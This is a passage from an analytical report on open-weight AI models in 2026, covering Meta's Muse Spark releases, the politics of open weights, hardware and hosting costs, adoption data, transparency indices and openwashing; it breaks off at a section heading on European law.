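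In August, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. 'restrictions'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Meta would also publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Meta released them on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that the two are the same model. By then it was no longer Meta's best model, because the company had brought out Muse Spark 1.3 and, three days earlier, Muse Wonder.

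Nobody outside Meta can download Muse Wonder. When *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) covered the launch, Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said soon afterwards that the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. This policy resembles that of a leading developer, though Meta is not clearly one. In November, Artificial Analysis scored the standard version of Muse Wonder 21 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

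#### Did safety decide it?

Meta cited safety when it declined to publish the first Muse Spark, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI* (2026). Six months later it published a newer version. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta says that it did additional safety training for the open release and that the model met the company's thresholds for severe risks. That could be reason enough for Meta to change its mind.

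Another explanation is that Moonshot had published Kimi K3 in July. Once people can download a strong model from one developer, releasing a second one of similar ability adds less danger and gives away less commercial advantage. A company that cares only about safety would therefore keep a new model closed until others had caught up and then publish it, and so would a company that cares only about money. The timing of Meta's releases is consistent with either motive.

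The other details a company withholds along with a model's weights may be more informative about why it closed the model. Meta did not disclose how many weights the first Muse Spark had. Nobody could use that number to make a weapon, but a competitor could use it to estimate Meta's costs. Withholding it suggests that commercial secrecy played some part in the decision, though it doesn't show that the safety concerns were insincere.

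European law offers a smaller incentive to publish. Kitson and Constantin both explain that the EU's AI Act exempts genuinely open source models from some documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risks. Muse Glimmer, with its Apache licence, may benefit. Muse Spark Open seems less likely to qualify because its licence has commercial limits.

#### Zuckerberg's letter

Zuckerberg published *The Future is for Everyone* on the day Meta released Muse Glimmer. In the letter, he argues that safety comes from a balance of power. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. He applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity, business and government, and concludes that the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep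 them for themselves.

The comparison works best where each side's tools offset the other's, as lawyers' tools often do. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because an attacker needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to protect everybody. Zuckerberg acknowledges that there is little precedent here and says Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples emerge.

His argument also supports wide access more than downloadable weights. A free app used by billions of people would give each of them the lawyer, which is most of what Meta plans to offer. Meta promised only "some open source models" in the letter, so it broke no promise by keeping Muse Wonder closed. Downloadable weights do matter to his argument if the company running the app could itself become too powerful. Publishing only an older model would then solve only part of the problem.

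He has also changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, about how much a developer loses by releasing a model openly. In 2024 he said a release would not give away a massive advantage, but in the letter he wrote that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". Meta kept Muse Spark 1.2 exclusive for at least 66 days between announcing the plan and publishing the weights.

The letter proposes that Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases and check each model against them. Such a commitment could make Meta's stated safety reasons easier to believe, particularly if the board blocked a profitable release or published its reasons.

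### Followers that stay closed

When Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, OpenAI was clearly ahead of both Anthropic and Google, yet both kept their best models closed. So falling behind doesn't usually make a company publish its strongest model. The claim that leaders close their models holds up better. The developers with the strongest models in late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all withhold the weights of those models.

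Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, closed while publishing smaller ones. In 2026 it published the largest Qwen 3.8 model with limits on commercial use. It trailed the American leaders both times, so rank can't explain the change. Its cloud business seems more relevant, because Alibaba can charge for hosting a model whether or not the weights are public, but earns more if nobody else can host it. Xu and colleagues use Alibaba as their main example for this reason. They also cite Hugging Face's count of more than 150,000 published adaptations of Qwen models. That is a lot of use, but they note that such counts don't measure how hard customers would find it to leave.

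In his 2024 interview, Liang Wenfeng said that DeepSeek would not go closed, after the interviewer pointed out that OpenAI and Mistral had both moved towards closed models. DeepSeek has kept its word so far, but it has never had the best model, so it has given up less by publishing than a leader would. If it took a large lead and still published everything, that would be strong evidence that some developers value openness for its own sake. For now, its behaviour fits both Liang's explanation and the commercial one.

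Moonshot's strongest models also fit the rule that developers trailing the leaders release their models openly. Its licence suggests that this rule might change, because a developer that can charge other companies for hosting its models has less reason to close them as they improve.

### The open-weights letter

The argument over openness became more political after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026. A week later, a group of American companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They wrote that open weights let start-ups and universities use advanced models without training their own, lower prices through competition, and protect customers from dependence on one supplier. They also asked the government to fund shared computing and datasets and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

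They also defended distillation as a normal technique, while accepting that targeted laws should deal with unlawful copying from closed models. On safety, they conceded that a developer loses control of its weights once it publishes them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They replied that closed models can also fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and that defenders against cyberattacks need capable models of their own.

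Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign, and Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. The August list also includes Amazon, AMD, IBM, Hugging Face and Mistral, but not Anthropic or Apple. Absence from the list doesn't prove opposition. The list also omits the non-profit Ai2, which publishes more about its models than almost anyone, and Thinking Machines, which releases open-weight models and joined a similar alliance that Nvidia launched the following Monday.

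Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that more capable open-weight models become harder to control because nobody can recall or update them after release. According to eWeek, the company says it doesn't support a ban but wants stronger safety testing for more capable releases.

### Washington and Chinese models

The Trump administration was debating what to do about Chinese models when the letter appeared, though the letter doesn't mention China. Axios reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, had publicly championed open weights, while other officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models. The administration has promised to crack down on Chinese distillation, according to Sentinel Colorado, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek of it earlier in the year.

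Zuckerberg was more direct than the July letter. He opposed restricting foreign open models, arguing that this would deny people the best open models and further centralise power over AI. He wrote that America should compete by making better open models, and that its developers need fewer restrictions on training data and distillation to do so. He supported export controls on chips, which slow foreign laboratories without taking any models away from American users.

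The US government has since moved towards restrictions, at least for its own use. TechCentral.ie reported in October that federal agencies may no longer use DeepSeek. On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that build on Chinese open-weight models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs called the trend a security risk, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models instead.

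The chairs also warned that removing the models later would take years. If so, customers learn a great deal that they can't use elsewhere, as in Xu and colleagues' theory when $k$ is high. That seems plausible for a company that has fine-tuned a model and built its tests around it, but less so for one that only sends requests through a standard interface. A ban would therefore cost the first company more than the second.

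Downloading a Chinese company's model is also safer in one respect than using its app, because customers who run the model on their own computers need not send any data to China. Regulators would miss this difference if they treated the app and the weights alike. Customers still have to worry about hidden behaviour in the model and about relying on a foreign developer for the next version.

### Does it matter who profits?

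Axios observes that a company's source of income helps predict its position on open weights. The prediction works well for most of the companies in the debate:

| Company | Main income | Likely effect of good open-weight models | Signed the July letter? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | Chips | More customers for chips | Yes, at the start |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | More customers for its cloud | Yes, at the start |
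| Meta | Advertising | Cheaper AI for its apps | Yes, at the start |
| DoorDash | Deliveries | Cheaper AI | Yes |
| OpenAI | Closed models | Pressure on prices | Yes, within days |
| Anthropic | Closed models | Pressure on prices | No |

OpenAI is the exception. It earns its money in much the same way as Anthropic, but it signed the letter, perhaps because the letter didn't commit anyone to publishing a model. Meta's revenue doesn't fully explain Zuckerberg's position either. He argued against a ban on Chinese models, even though it would have removed the strongest competitors to Muse Spark Open. But he also wants American developers to have more freedom to learn from other companies' models, which would help Meta.

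A financial interest is a reason to give a company's endorsement less weight. If Nvidia were 95% likely to sign such a letter whether open weights made the world safer or more dangerous, its signature would be no evidence either way. Anthropic's warning about open weights would also be no evidence if the company would have issued it whatever the risks were. PPC Land points out that Zuckerberg never mentions advertising in his letter, though it brought Meta $59.36 billion in a single quarter. This is relevant to how readers judge what he writes about his motives.

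Anthropic would gain from restrictions, but that has no bearing on whether Amodei's arguments are right. He is correct that nobody can recall published weights, and the companies that signed the July letter concede this. They disagree with him about whether the benefits are worth that loss of control. The answer depends on how much harm people do with open models and how much defenders gain from them. Matt Lane, a lawyer at the digital rights group Fight for the Future, told reporters that Zuckerberg was "annoyingly out of touch on his best day" but right about the importance of open source AI.

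## Who can actually use the released models?

Zuckerberg argues that open models spread power widely. A permissive licence does give everyone the right to use a model, but people also need a computer that can run it, or the money to rent one. Many people can run a small open-weight model on a computer they already own, but very few can run the largest ones.

### How much hardware does a model need?

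To answer quickly, chips need the model's weights in their own memory. Developers often train with two bytes per weight, then round each weight to half a byte (four bits), usually at the cost of a little accuracy. A model with a trillion weights then takes up

$$10^{12} \times 0.5 \text{ bytes} = 500 \text{ gigabytes}$$

A common type of data-centre chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. The weights alone need seven of these chips, because six hold only 480 gigabytes. The chips also need memory for the text being processed, and most servers have eight chips.

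| Model | Weights | Memory at half a byte each | 80-gigabyte chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8, smaller version | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 1, mostly empty |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 120 billion | 60 GB | 1 |
| A trillion-weight model | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |

The figure for K3 is slightly too low. Thunder Compute, a chip rental company, says K3 needs about 1,560 gigabytes, which would take 20 chips. K3's four-bit format also stores a scaling number for every 32 weights, which accounts for about half of the difference.

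K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights, less than 4%, for each token. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed. LLM Gateway's *Kimi K3 Open Weights Are Out* explains that all of the model's experts have to be in memory somewhere, since the next token may need different ones.

Newer chips have enough memory to run K3 on one machine, though few organisations own such a machine. Dell's copy of the Moonshot AI download page lists K3 as compatible with a server built around Nvidia's B300 chips, eight of which hold more than 2,000 gigabytes. People with less hardware have to use a weaker model. In September 2026, Mozilla found that the best model for a single server scored ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best for a single chip scored 23 points below.

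### Why most users rent

Suppose a company rents 20 chips to run K3 at $2 an hour each, the rate DeepSeek assumed for its own chips. It pays $960 a day even if nobody uses the model. Through Moonshot's API, a request with 5,000 tokens of input and 1,000 tokens of output costs

$$5{,}000 \times \frac{\$3}{10^6} + 1{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{10^6} = \$0.03$$

The company would have to send 32,000 such requests a day before its own chips became cheaper, and it would still need engineers to look after them. A host can spread the cost of chips and engineers across many customers. Thunder Compute calls a hosted API "the practical path" for K3, although it makes its money by renting out chips.

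Developers report similar obstacles with open models in general. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But open models made it into working products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The most common complaint was the cost of infrastructure or computing (27%), followed by security, privacy or compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%). Only 17% said the models weren't good enough.

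Developers who had stopped using open models mentioned cost about as often as those who had continued, but they were more likely to mention operational problems. Cost may therefore not be what makes people give up. Larger companies did no better at getting open models into production, so Mozilla blames a lack of good tools rather than a lack of money.

### What competition does to the price

Competition among the hosts of a permissively licensed model should push its price towards the cost of running it. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) compared prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many hosts. Sixteen hosts offered DeepSeek-V3, but only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five sources charged the same price for Claude Sonnet 4, presumably because Anthropic set it.

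In the summer of 2025, customers paid an average of $0.23 per million tokens for open models, 87% less than the $1.86 they paid for closed ones. Nagle and Yue attribute this mainly to competition. They found that open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the correlation was only −0.23, so the number of hosts accounts for about 5% of the variation in the logarithm of price. Some of that correlation may arise because small models that are cheap to serve attract more hosts. The two averages also cover different models, and many of the open ones would have been fairly cheap to run whoever hosted them.

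Competition did less at first for K3, whose hosts mostly matched Moonshot's own price.

### What do downloads measure?

Developers often cite download counts as evidence that people use their models. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (Osborne, Ding and Kirk, 2024) analyzed records of 348,181 Hugging Face models, collected in October 2023. About 71% had no downloads, and 1%, roughly 3,500 models, accounted for 99% of all downloads.

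This doesn't mean that only a few people benefit from open models. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, and many uploads are experiments that nobody else was likely to want. The study is better evidence of who makes the popular models. Osborne and colleagues also counted how often people built models into the demonstration apps that Hugging Face hosts. Of the 100 models used most in these apps, Meta made eight and Google seven, more than any other organisation.

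*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's internal records of 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. Only 2,875 different models were ever among the 200 most downloaded in a week, and they accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Among models less than a year old, the publisher with the most downloads in the final year was lmstudio-community, which repackages other people's models so that they run on personal computers. It had 16.4% of those downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek. This is good evidence that many people want to run models themselves, at least small ones.

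Download counts are a poor measure of use. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that its servers count requests for certain files, so the count can't show what happened to the model afterwards. A hosting company that downloads K3 once and serves a million people adds one download, while an automated software test that loads a tiny model every day for a year could add 365. Longpre and colleagues found that outdated software keeps loading models from before 2023 that hardly anyone uses. They counted at most one download per user per day, and for some results they left out models more than a year old.

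It is also unclear who should get credit when somebody downloads an adapted model. Downloads of a compressed Qwen model could count towards Alibaba or towards the person who compressed it, and Longpre and colleagues consider both choices valid.

### How much would customers save by switching?

Records of paid requests are better evidence of use, though they leave out people who run models on their own computers. From May to September 2025, open models handled about 21% of the tokens on OpenRouter and earned about 4% of the revenue. Nagle and Yue found this surprisingly low, since open models scored about 90% as well as closed ones on a test of graduate-level science. When they compared models with similar prices and test scores, the open ones were used 63% to 88% less.

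They then estimated what customers could have saved. For each closed model in each week, they looked for an open model that was cheaper and scored higher on the same test. One version of Qwen, for example, scored 75% on the science test and cost $0.18 per million tokens, while GPT-4.1 scored 67% and cost $2.00. Wherever such a model existed, they imagined that every customer switched to it. Spending on OpenRouter fell by 70.6% in their middle estimate. They put the whole market for 2025 at $35.1 billion, so the savings forgone were

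$$0.706 \times \$35.1 \text{ billion} \approx \$24.8 \text{ billion}$$

Other assumptions gave anything from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

The estimate probably overstates what customers would gain. It treats test scores as a complete measure of quality, but open-weight models tend to do better on public tests than on private ones. It also compares prices per token, although one model may need more tokens than another to finish the same job. Customers may have had good reasons to stay, such as the cost of switching or distrust of a foreign developer, and Nagle and Yue say they can't separate these from ignorance. OpenRouter handled about 1% of the market, so a small error in its data becomes a large one in the market total.

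Some of the savings also have little to do with openness. Nagle and Yue ran the calculation in reverse and asked what users of open models would pay if those models disappeared. The answer for the whole market was only $350 million to $1.23 billion, partly because many of these users could move to a cheap closed model. Customers of expensive closed models could make the same move. (Nagle also works for the Linux Foundation, which promotes open source software.)

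### Adoption by firms in 2026

Firms have since moved towards open-weight models quickly. The best monthly record comes from Vercel, which runs a service that passes requests from companies' apps to AI models. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers April to July, and Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, reports the figures for August:

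| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

The August figures imply that the average open-weight token cost about an eighth as much as the average closed one. Customers seem to use the two kinds for different work. In July, Anthropic's models accounted for 65% of the spending and 30% of the tokens. Dhruv Amin, whose company makes an app-building tool, compared using the strongest models for every task to "chartering a jet to cross the street" (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*).

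Open-weight models' share of tokens depends heavily on whose customers are counted. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that these models handled 7.3% of corporate customers' tokens at the data company Databricks in July, a fifth of Vercel's figure for the same month. By November the Databricks share had reached 30.9%. The rapid growth at both companies is more convincing than either percentage.

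Token share also doesn't measure how many people use open-weight models. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) found that software agents, which may call a model many times to finish one task, sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November, up from 19% a year earlier. A few companies that use agents heavily could therefore raise the open-weight share a great deal. In June, when open-weight models handled 29% of Vercel's tokens, only about one in eight of its large business customers had one in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

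Vercel's July figures cover only models that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai served themselves. Customers using these services sent requests to the developers' computers and paid by the token, as they would have with a closed model. They may have benefited from lower prices and from knowing they could leave, but they didn't use the released weights.

### What an API can't offer

Some people need the weights themselves. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without any signal, because the model is small enough to fit on the phone. Even a free API would not work there, because it needs a connection.

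Researchers can also adapt released models to languages with few speakers. A commercial developer has little reason to improve its model's Norwegian, and its customers can't retrain the model themselves. Norwegian researchers built NorMistral by further training the French company Mistral's released weights on Norwegian text. Several developers whom Linåker and colleagues interviewed also wanted to cover more languages. In New Zealand, a Māori broadcaster makes speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. This project is valuable partly because it isn't fully open. The communities control the model and don't have to hand over their data to get it.

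A hospital or bank might likewise run a model on its own computers to keep patients' records or customers' accounts private. Closed developers instead offer a contract in which they promise to meet health-privacy rules and delete the data immediately. Many organisations will find that good enough, and a carelessly run local system could be less secure than a well-run API. But an organisation that signs such a contract has to trust the supplier to keep its promise, while a local model can run on a machine with no outside connection.

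Downloaded weights are also harder to take away. Vercel reports that Claude Fable 5 returned on 1 July 2026 after a three-week export-control suspension. Its total use soon recovered, but nine in ten teams using it in July had not used it before, so most earlier customers had apparently switched to something else. A customer with its own copy of an open-weight model would not have needed a replacement.

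### Is it enough to release the weights?

Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that releasing a model's weights isn't enough to make it widely usable. They write that "if open source is to win, it must go public." Ordinary open source software runs on cheap computers, they point out, so almost anyone with the skill can use it, change it and share the result, whereas large models need expensive chips at every stage. They call weights on their own "inert" and compare them to a free library so large that visitors must hire a private guide to find a book.

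They also worry that developers of open models get less data on how their models are used. When people use a closed model, its developer can use their questions and complaints to improve the next version. An open-weight model runs on many hosts, which seldom share what they learn, so the original developer may never find out where the model fails. Even if computing became cheap, closed developers would still have an advantage that grows as more people use their products.

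Their remedy is public AI, in which public institutions pay for computing, host models and answer to the public for how they run them. One early example is the Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit that uses donated computing to offer free access to Apertus, a Swiss national model. Another is OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 European institutions that has received more than 10 million chip-hours on public supercomputers. That is over three times what DeepSeek reported for training V3, although the chips differ.

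The results so far are modest. Tan and colleagues admit that the quality of OpenEuroLLM's models is "still unremarkable", and that European countries had earlier spread their computing over so many national models that none could reach the frontier. They cite CLAP, an audio model from the non-profit LAION with 14 million downloads a month, as evidence that public support can work. But CLAP is an older model, and automatic software inflates the download counts of older models most. Several of the position paper's contributors, including Tan, belong to an organisation that promotes public AI.

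Their claim that only "a small elite" can use open weights is true of running K3 but not of using open models in general. A university that gave 10,000 students 20 requests a day each, with 6,000 tokens per request, would use 1.2 billion tokens a day. At the average open-model price that Nagle and Yue found, this would cost $276 a day, or about $100,000 a year. K3 would cost about $2.2 million a year if 1,000 of the tokens in each request were output. Many universities could afford $100,000 a year, and the price is that low partly because developers published their weights.

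Customers also gain from being able to leave a supplier, which Armilla AI's *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models* calls an "exit right". (Armilla insures AI systems, so it benefits when more companies use them.) This right limits what the supplier can charge, even if the customer never leaves. Suppose a customer buys a billion tokens a month, another host offers the same model at $3 per million, and moving would cost $6,000. Spread over a year, the move adds $0.50 per million tokens, so the current host can't charge much more than $3.50. With a closed model, the customer would have to find a different model that works as well.

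Tan and colleagues reply that "Access is not governance". A developer can stop releasing its models, as they feared Meta would, or tighten the licence on the next one. Meta has since released open weights again, which weakens the example but supports the point that the company decides. Customers who can switch hosts still can't choose what data the next model is trained on or which languages it covers. The exit right gives them the current model at a fair price, but they depend on somebody else to train a better one.

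Public funding could reduce that dependence if it went toward training models. If it covered only running them, much of the benefit would go to companies that already give their models away. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that Meta would gain from publicly funded computing, and Nvidia would probably sell many of the chips.

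## Does an open release show how the model was made?

A customer who can run an open-weight model on any host may still know very little about its training data, what it cost to develop, or how its developer tested it for risks. The developer has to disclose these facts separately, and the developer of a closed model can disclose them too.

### How to score disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most thorough attempt to measure what AI companies disclose. (A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many purposes.) Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities have published it since 2023. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's main model, and gave one point for each yes:

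- 34 questions cover how the company made the model, including its data, computing power, energy use and cost.
- 30 cover the model itself, including its size, abilities and risk tests.
- 36 cover what happens after release, including rules on use and reports of misuse.

One of the 100 questions is whether the weights are public, so a company gains only a single point directly by releasing them.

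The team asked 23 companies to answer the questions, and seven did. For six others, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Anthropic, the team looked for answers in public documents with help from an AI agent. Two researchers separately scored each answer, agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions, and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

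The final average was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

### Do open-weight developers disclose more?

The five companies with open-weight models scored higher for transparency on average, with 50 points against 35 for the eight companies with closed models. But the open-weight average depends heavily on IBM and on AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that scored 66. The median score was 32 for the open-weight companies and 37 for the closed ones.

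The best-known developers on each side differ less in what they disclose about data than their reputations suggest:

| Company | Weights of the scored model | Data, out of 17 | Computing, out of 9 | Model information, out of 4 | Risks and safeguards, out of 10 | Total, out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | Open | 17 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 95 |
| DeepSeek | Open | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 32 |
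| Meta | Open | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 31 |
| Alibaba | Open | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 26 |
| Anthropic | Closed | 3 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 46 |
| Google | Closed | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 41 |
| OpenAI | Closed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 35 |

(The data column combines the questions on where a company got its data with those on what the data contained. The total includes questions that the other columns leave out.)

DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged fewer than four of the 17 points for data, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI averaged fewer than three. The open-weight companies scored much higher on basic information about the model, but anyone with the files can see its size and architecture. DeepSeek also disclosed more than most about computing. Anthropic and OpenAI scored higher on risks and safeguards, which matter at least as much to someone deciding whether a model is safe to use.

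The way the team gathered information may have lowered the scores of DeepSeek and Alibaba. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points and the others 25, partly because a company could put new information in its report. But the others also seem to have been less forthcoming in general. On six questions that the team could check from public material alone, they averaged 3.5 points, compared with 4.6 for the companies that wrote reports.

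A developer's transparency seems to depend more on who buys its models than on whether it releases the weights. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, and Writer scored 72 without releasing the weights of its main model. A bank that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of the legal risk, so it has good reason to ask about the training data. In advertising to such customers, IBM points out that some other models were trained on pirated material.

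IBM also disclosed that its Granite model cost an estimated $10 million, of which only $2 million went on the final run of the main training. This breakdown suggests how much a figure for the training run alone, such as DeepSeek's for V3, can leave out. But Granite is a small model, with 8 billion weights. IBM has shown that a company can disclose almost everything and stay in business, though not that a company competing at the frontier could.

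### Companies disclosed less in 2025

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. These scores exaggerate the decline in 2025, because the team introduced 55 new questions, kept only nine of the old ones unchanged, and tightened many of the rest. It also scored four companies for the first time, all of which did badly. Without them, the 2025 average would have been 49.

Still, some companies became more secretive. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) adds that only 30% of the companies asked to submit reports agreed, down from 74% the year before.

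Meta is the most useful case here because it released the weights of the model that the Foundation Model Transparency Index scored each year. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that Meta came first in 2023 with Llama 2. Meta's score then fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025. Some of the drop is due to stricter questions, but IBM faced the same questions and rose from 64 to 95. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. Anyone could still download Meta's model, but they could learn less about how Meta had made it.

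### What comes with the weights

The European Open Source AI Index, run from Radboud University in the Netherlands, covers only models that their developers present as open. It grew out of a list that its founders started in July 2023, according to Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025). The index assesses what people can obtain (data, weights and training code), how well the developer has documented it, and the terms of use. It assesses the data for the main training separately from the data for fine-tuning because developers often publish only the fine-tuning data.

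In August 2026, the index listed more than 120 systems, apparently in order of openness. The Swiss model Apertus and Ai2's Olmo were among the first four. Kimi K2.5 and Z.ai's GLM were far down the list, and Alibaba's Qwen was close to the bottom.

IBM's Granite was in the lower half, which is surprising given that IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the transparency index. The European researchers looked at a newer version of Granite, which may partly explain the difference. They also put more weight on what outsiders can obtain, whereas a company can earn many of the transparency index's points by describing its practices and policies.

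Developers can earn a good mark for data on the European index by disclosing different amounts of information. Blankvoort (2026), in *Assessing data transparency*, distinguishes a list of sources, the exact proportions in the mixture, the filtering method, and the full dataset, and the index accepts any one of them as satisfactory. A novelist can use a list of sources to check whether a developer used her books, but a researcher who wants to repeat the training needs far more.

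None of the sixteen notable releases Mozilla checked came with the data recipe, but in the same report Mozilla praises the Swiss consortium behind Apertus for releasing its data. Mozilla presumably chose well-known releases, and the developers of well-known models rarely publish their data.

Users have also been moving away from models with disclosed data, whose share of downloads was falling in Longpre and colleagues' study of 2.2 billion Hugging Face downloads. People mostly choose a model for what it can do, and the strongest models now come without their data, so the decline needn't mean that people object to disclosure or have stopped caring about it.

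### Kimi K3 beside Olmo 3

Kimi K3 and Olmo 3 are examples of the two kinds of release. Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight model when it came out in July 2026. Olmo 3 came out in late 2025, and Artificial Analysis (2025) gave the Olmo family 89 points, the highest score on its own openness index.

| Part | Kimi K3 | Olmo 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Yes, 2.8 trillion | Yes, 32 billion in the larger version |
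| Licence | Conditions for large resellers and very successful products | Permissive |
| Software for running the model | Yes, including some that makes it faster | Yes |
| Software for preparing data and training | No | Yes |
| Main training data | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning data | No | Yes, a collection called Dolci |
| Account of how it learned to reason | Partial | Full |

Access to the data matters for something as basic as reading a test score. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and 200 of them were in the training data. A model answers 90% of those 200 correctly and 60% of the other 800. Its score is

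$$0.2 \times 90\% + 0.8 \times 60\% = 66\%$$

although 60% is the better estimate of how it would do on new questions. With Olmo, anyone can search the data for the 200 questions and remove them from the test. With K3, outsiders have to write new questions. Closed developers don't provide this information either. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies, IBM included, disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

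The comparison isn't entirely fair to Moonshot, because K3 has almost 90 times as many weights as the larger Olmo 3, and Ai2 is a non-profit that doesn't have to protect sales. Someone who needs the most capable model they can download will choose K3, even though they will know less about it.

### Why developers withhold the data

Copyright is probably the strongest reason developers don't disclose their training data. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over its use of their books. A developer that publishes a full list of its sources makes it easier for other copyright holders to sue, so it faces more legal risk than one that used the same material but kept its sources secret. A developer that publishes the texts themselves may be copying them unlawfully a second time. Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union*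 (2026) describes how copyright rules also constrain European research groups that receive public money to build open source models.

Developers also withhold details because of competition. Choosing, cleaning and mixing data takes skill and many expensive experiments, and a competitor who knew the final recipe could skip much of that work. According to Wan and colleagues, Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions by saying that the information was proprietary. Google worried that competitors could combine small disclosures to work out its methods. It also argued that attackers who knew its data sources could plant harmful material in them.

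Some training data is personal. Developers train on public web pages that mention private people, and some also use conversations with their customers. Nobody can reliably withdraw a dataset after thousands of people have downloaded it.

A developer might also be hiding distillation. If it had used a competitor's outputs against that competitor's terms, the published data would contain the evidence. Open-weight developers have faced many such accusations. But their silence about data is very weak evidence for them, because almost all developers are silent, including the closed companies that make the accusations. Suppose 98% of developers that distilled a rival's model would withhold their data, and so would 90% of those that didn't. If an observer thought at first that the chance of distillation was 50%, silence should raise it only to

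$$\frac{0.98 \times 0.5}{0.98 \times 0.5 + 0.90 \times 0.5} \approx 52\%$$

Milgrom's theory of disclosure does not apply here because AI developers have several innocent reasons for keeping quiet. Buyers should assume the worst about a silent seller only if the seller has no such reason.

These reasons apply less well to some other facts that companies withhold. A developer could publish how much electricity it used without exposing anyone's private information or inviting a copyright suit, yet 10 of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information about environmental impact.

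### Openwashing

Critics call it openwashing when a company describes a release as open or open source but withholds what those words imply. *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) uses 14 dimensions, from training data to licences, to assess models whose developers call them open. According to OpenUK's *State of Open* (2024), the results for 45 text and image models showed that openwashing was widespread and that companies including Meta, Mistral and Microsoft did it regularly.

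An open source licence can mislead people even when the developer describes it accurately, because it covers only what the developer chose to release. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, five of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have approved open source software licences.

A company can also publish an app's code without revealing how the underlying model was made. When the Swiss firm Proton launched its assistant Lumo in 2025, it advertised that the code was "fully open source", so anyone could verify that the product was private. Dingemanse (2025) objected that Proton didn't name the language models behind Lumo. An app's code can help people check how the app handles their messages, but not what data the model was trained on. Lumo ranked last on the European list in August 2026.

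Some companies have become more careful with their words. The letter that Microsoft, Nvidia and others signed in July 2026 used the accurate term "open weights", but Zuckerberg's letter two weeks later still promised "open source models".

### What the label brings in European law

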